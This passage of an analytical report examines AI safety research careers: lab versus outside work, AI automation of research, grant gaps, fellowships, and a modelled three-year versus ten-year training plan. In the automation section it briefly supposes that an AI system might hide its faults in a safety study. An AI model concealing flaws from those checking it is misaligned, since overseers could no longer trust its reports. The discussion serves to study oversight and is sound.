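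The case for working at a lab also starts with access. Someone inside can study a model before its release, with computing power that no university has, and can argue against the release if the results are bad. Anthropic has also hoped to influence its rivals by demonstrating high safety standards. Shaya Zarkesh, a former researcher there, disputes this in a letter to former colleagues. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Zarkesh thinks a good example has little effect on companies that don't trust or talk to one another.

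Recent events give each side some support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic pressing their employers for change, which they could not have done in the same way from a university. Jacob Coxon instead drew public attention by announcing on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public concern about AI risk then surged, although AI company chiefs' calls for a slowdown also contributed. Coxon's resignation probably had influence because few people had done the same, and a tenth or twentieth such resignation would attract less notice.

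Nobody has measured how labs respond when a safety researcher leaves, which is the effect that matters most. A lab might hire someone equally careful, hire someone less careful or leave the post empty. If good replacements are easy to find, a departure does little harm to the lab's safety work and adds to the expertise outside. If they are scarce, as Project Tailwind suggests, each departure weakens that work, and each hire from a university or non-profit weakens the institution the researcher left. Job advertisements give only a hint of the companies' priorities. Epoch AI found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Safety teams could still have grown, since these are shares of advertised jobs, not counts of staff.

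Safety researchers are getting more ways to work with AI labs without joining them. Redwood's researchers, for example, investigated OpenAI as outsiders. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). But the labs still decide who may come in, and evaluators who hope to return have a reason to soften their criticism.

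### How AI changes the need for people

Counts of researchers may become a poorer measure of how much research gets done, because AI now does part of it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's figure that the median researcher there has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If the agents' work could fully replace a person's, one researcher with agents would do about as much as four without them.

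Safety research probably speeds up by less, because some of it is hard to hand over to AI. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, 60 for writing code and running experiments and 40 for choosing the question and checking the results. If AI cuts the 60 days to 6, the project takes 46 days, and the researcher can finish about twice as many projects. Even if AI cut the 60 days to zero, the other 40 would remain, and the researcher could finish at most two and a half times as many.

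Whether the field then needs fewer people depends on how much there is to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing more of AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. If labs produced three times as many systems that needed examining, and examining each one took 46 days instead of 100, the field would need 38% more researchers.

Checking is also the task researchers have most reason not to delegate to AI, because a system that hides its faults might hide them in a safety study too. DARPA includes this problem in its 15 challenges and asks for ways to evaluate science done by AI and to test whether automated judges are reliable. Until someone solves it, people with enough experience to read the results well have to check them.

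Automation also adds to the labs' advantage. Their researchers use unreleased models as assistants, while university teams must pay to use public ones. The Paris Peace Forum notes that a model's measured abilities keep rising as evaluators use more computing power, so a team on a small budget will underestimate what the model can do. A grant that covers only salaries therefore buys less independent scrutiny than it used to.

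AI's effect on newcomers could last the longest. Many young researchers learn to judge results by coding and running experiments, which are the tasks AI takes over first. An organisation can save money by giving these tasks to AI and hiring only experienced people, who are already scarce. If every organisation did that, the field would have fewer people able to check AI's work in ten years.

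## Which funding terms protect careers and independence?

A funder who wants to keep training junior safety researchers has to decide the terms of the funding as well as the amount. The best evidence on terms comes from economists who matched American universities' grant payrolls to tax records, which let them follow everyone on a grant, including students and technicians, after the funding changed. Most of the evidence concerns biomedicine, where salaries are the main cost. AI safety researchers also need computing power and access to models, so some findings apply to them better than others.

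### When private money replaces public money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) used records from 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 to test how replacing federal funding with company funding affects researchers.

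Babina and colleagues found 61 federal programmes in narrow fields whose budgets fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Many of these cuts were accidents of budgeting, such as when officials increased one programme by taking money from others, so they probably had little to do with how promising the science was. The researchers compared about 1,300 people who had relied on one of these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut. As a check, they looked at patents and start-ups in the same fields across the whole economy, where federal grants matter little, and found no change.

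On average the programmes' budgets halved and recovered within three years. The researchers' own federal funding fell by 28% and stayed down, but their total funding fell by only 14% because private money filled part of the gap. In fields that usually attract some private funding, it rose by 29%, although that estimate is imprecise.

| Outcome for a researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Publications | 15% fewer |
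| Publications in basic research | 26% fewer |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | about doubled, from 0.23% |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | about 80% lower |
| Chance of working at a university | about 30% lower |

The fall in total publications is the least certain of these results, because it loses statistical significance under other reasonable assumptions about the errors. The falls in basic and highly cited papers remain significant. Most of the extra patents were seldom cited by later inventors. Pentagon-funded scientists in the 1970s also left universities and patented more.

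Babina and colleagues think papers fell and patents rose mainly because private sponsors want to own what they pay for. A shortage of money alone would explain the fall in papers but not the rise in patents. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to use their results, but a contract between New York University's medical school and a company made all the results the company's property and confidential information. More than 40% of company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

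Ownership of results matters a great deal in AI safety, even though patents matter much less. A frontier lab that funds research on its own model has an obvious reason to withhold a bad result. Because it controls access to the model, it can also set conditions on research it doesn't fund, so a professor with only federal money might still need the lab's permission to publish. The study is less informative about foundations, which fund much of AI safety, because it doesn't separate the effects of non-profits and companies within its "private" category. A foundation with nothing to sell has less reason to keep results secret, though it still chooses which topics to fund.

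Having several years left on a grant also gave researchers some protection from a cut outside their control. Federal funding fell by about 39% for people whose grants were at least two years old when the cut came, but by only 20% for those with newer grants. The increase in patenting came entirely from people with older grants.

### One late renewal

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines a much smaller disturbance, delays in renewing NIH grants. The standard NIH research grant lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory applies to renew it. The study includes only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. About a fifth of these renewals arrived more than 30 days late, often because Congress had passed the budget late or the first application had failed.

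In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap raised the share of people with no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or almost 40%. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and close to zero for professors. The overall effect lasted at least five years. People who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than their peers in laboratories without a gap.

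Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census to trace the missing people. About half had left the country, including 70% of the students and postdoctoral researchers. Most of the American-born people who had stopped working were still in the United States, while nearly all of the foreign-born had left. Nearly nine in ten of the missing people published less than before, so few seem to have continued their research at the same pace abroad. Some people moved to American companies sooner than they otherwise would have, but their peers had caught up within two years.

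These laboratories had about eight people each, so a gap led to the loss of roughly one person for every four laboratories. By the study's estimate, gaps account for about 5% of the people in the sample who were not working in the United States. Late renewals are therefore a minor cause of lost scientists, but a wasteful one, because the NIH went on to fund the work in every case.

The comparison is fairly convincing. The laboratories with gaps had been publishing about 12 papers a year, against 9 for the others, so they were not obviously weaker. Laboratories with several grants lost nobody when one was late, presumably because they could move salaries to another grant. Oddly, gaps of one to three months did at least as much damage as longer ones. This may be chance, or people may leave because they don't know whether the money will come. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had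 already taken another job by the time the grant arrived.

Disruptions to American science since 2025 have been larger, but evidence of their effect on careers is still thin. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026), every junior scientist surveyed reported that delayed or cancelled federal funding had affected them somewhat or strongly, though scientists who had lost money were probably more likely to respond. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) finds that members of one professional society received about as much NIH funding in 2025 as in 2024, but that the kinds of work it supported changed dramatically. Even when total funding is steady, a late grant can hurt a new professor who has no other.

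Of these findings, the benefit of a second grant probably applies best to AI safety, where many organisations rely on one or two foundations. A funder that gives single grants to as many groups as possible will support more groups but leave each one fragile. Tham and colleagues raise the same concern about proposals to spread NIH grants more widely. AI Forge pays for 12 months of work at a time, which gives a team little protection unless the team has other money.

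An AI safety team can meet its payroll and still be unable to work if its computing credits run out or a company withdraws the model it was studying. Biologists mostly do not face this risk. The typical laboratory with one grant spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on outside suppliers, so a funding gap was almost entirely a payroll problem. Safety researchers are likely to lose less in earnings than biologists, because people who can train and test AI models have well-paid alternatives, but they may also leave sooner for the same reason.

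### Fellowship or assistantship?

Tham and colleagues suggest paying more students through fellowships, which would protect them when a supervisor's grant is late. An NIH taskforce had already recommended a shift from research assistantships to fellowships and traineeships (places that a university fills from a training grant). A fellow can also change supervisor more easily, so disagreeing with one should be safer.

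Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, examined what such a shift would do in biomedicine, using changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the students were. Extra fellowships and traineeships raised the number of graduate students, especially women, but students who had worked mainly as research assistants were more likely to take research jobs afterwards. Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, put that difference at 4.6 to 11 percentage points. They suggest a plausible reason: supervisors have more incentive to train an assistant whose work contributes to their own project. Fellows have more freedom, but they may get less of their supervisor's attention.

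*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) offers more favourable evidence on fellowships. It compares winners of the NSF's graduate fellowship with similar applicants who received an honourable mention but no money, a kind of comparison that the evaluations of the 1958 education act lacked. The fellowship raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of an academic research job by 4.3 percentage points, but had no clear effect on the chance of a tenure-track post. Fellows were also more likely to write papers with their supervisors, so the award doesn't seem to have isolated them.

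The two studies measured different jobs and made different comparisons. Many of the applicants with honourable mentions would have supported themselves by teaching, and teaching assistants do worst. Kinoshita and colleagues report how many American citizens and permanent residents had no job offer when they finished their doctorates between 1977 and 2016.

| Main source of support | Biology | Engineering and computer science | Physical sciences |
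|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 16.4% | 15.8% | 13.6% |
| Research assistantship | 15.7% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Teaching assistantship | 22.6% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

These figures are not adjusted for differences between students, and fellows may have been stronger to begin with. Still, research assistants did slightly better than fellows only in biology, so the biomedical result may not hold in computing. It is clearer that spending time on research, as a fellow or an assistant, is better than teaching to fund one's studies.

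Faculty at the University of Wisconsin complained in *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* that training grants cover only part of the cost, support few foreign students and focus too narrowly. Excluding foreign students would be a serious handicap in AI safety, which recruits from many countries.

The form of support may also matter less than the amount. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that the number of biomedical students closely followed the amount of NIH support available, whether it came as fellowships, traineeships or assistantships.

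For AI safety, the main weakness of an ordinary fellowship is that it pays for a person and little else. In 2021 the NSF's award was worth $138,000 over three years: $34,000 a year for the student and $12,000 a year for the university. A biology student with that award can use the supervisor's equipment. A student who wants to study a frontier model may still have to join a company's project to get computing power and model access, which would undo most of the independence the fellowship was meant to provide. A fellowship with a computing allowance, and with model access that the student keeps after changing supervisor, would give the student something closer to what the biologist has. None of these studies measured whether fellows were more willing to criticise a supervisor or sponsor, so the argument that fellowships protect independence rests on reasoning rather than data.

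### Three years or ten?

Suppose a funder has $90 million for training safety researchers and can spend it in a three-year surge or over ten years, tapering off at the end. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the field and the NSF award, and don't account for inflation.

- Trainees already have a technical degree and need two more years. A full doctorate, which *Are Graduate Students Rational?* takes to last six years, would not fit into the surge.
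- Each trainee costs $150,000 a year. About $46,000 of that matches the NSF award, and the rest pays for computing and supervision.
- Everyone finishes.
- Other employers can give lasting jobs to 30 of the programme's graduates each year. That is about a quarter of the jobs that growth of 21% would add to a field of 600.
- Anyone who has no job in the field in the year after finishing leaves it, and counts as stranded.

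| | Three-year surge | Ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| New trainees each year | 150 in years 1 and 2 | 36 in years 1 to 7, then 32, then 16 |
| Highest yearly spending | $45 million | $10.8 million |
| People trained | 300 | 300 |
| Trained by the end of year 3 | 300 | 72 |
| Posts that last | 60 | 256 |
| People stranded | 240 | 44 |

The two plans train the same number of people, but the surge sends them all onto the job market within two years. If one experienced researcher can supervise five trainees, the surge also needs 60 supervisors in its second year, a tenth of the existing field, while the ten-year programme never needs more than about 14. Some of the surge's money would probably go towards raising those 60 people's pay, as Goolsbee would predict. The taper leaves fewer of the last graduates without jobs and gives universities three years to find other work for the supervisors.

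A late renewal halfway through the ten-year programme would do much less harm than the end of the surge. If it affected 72 trainees as badly as late renewals affected biomedical trainees, about four more of them would stop working in the United States.

The case for the surge is that a lasting job matters little if the important work has to be done soon. If companies within a few years build AI systems that can do most human work, research on controlling them is most useful before then. The next table shows years of research, with a trainee counted as half a researcher.

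| Total research done by the end of | Three-year surge | Ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 330 years | 120 years |
| Year 6 | 510 years | 498 years |
| Year 10 | 750 years | 1,380 years |

By the end of year 3 the surge has produced nearly three times as much research as the ten-year programme, which catches up just after year 6. Suppose the funder thinks that research after year 3 will either be worthless, because advanced AI has arrived, or count in full until year 10. The surge produces 210 more years of useful research than the programme if AI arrives early and 630 fewer if it does not, so it is the better choice only if the chance of early arrival is above 75%.

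That threshold depends heavily on how many graduates other employers can hire. If they could take 100 a year instead of 30, the surge would strand 100 people rather than 240 and stay ahead until about year 12. That would make it the better choice under either forecast. Hiring on that scale is possible, since a surge might encourage universities and companies to create jobs, as the growth of physics departments did after Sputnik. But 100 a year is about four-fifths of all the jobs that 21% growth would add, and graduates of other programmes would also compete for those jobs.

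A funder who expects AI to take over much of the research has another reason to hurry, because someone who starts training in year 9 may find little left to do. But very short timelines weaken the case for training anyone. If advanced AI arrives after three years, the surge's first graduates will have had one year to use their training and the rest none. Hiring experienced people from neighbouring fields would produce results sooner. Buying computing power for researchers who already know what they want to test would too, without creating jobs that end when the money does.

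The surge also puts most of the risk on the trainees. Supporting the 240 stranded people for one more year would cost $36 million, or 40% of the budget, so a funder is unlikely to promise it. But a funder could tell applicants beforehand, at almost no cost, that four in five of them will probably have to leave the field.
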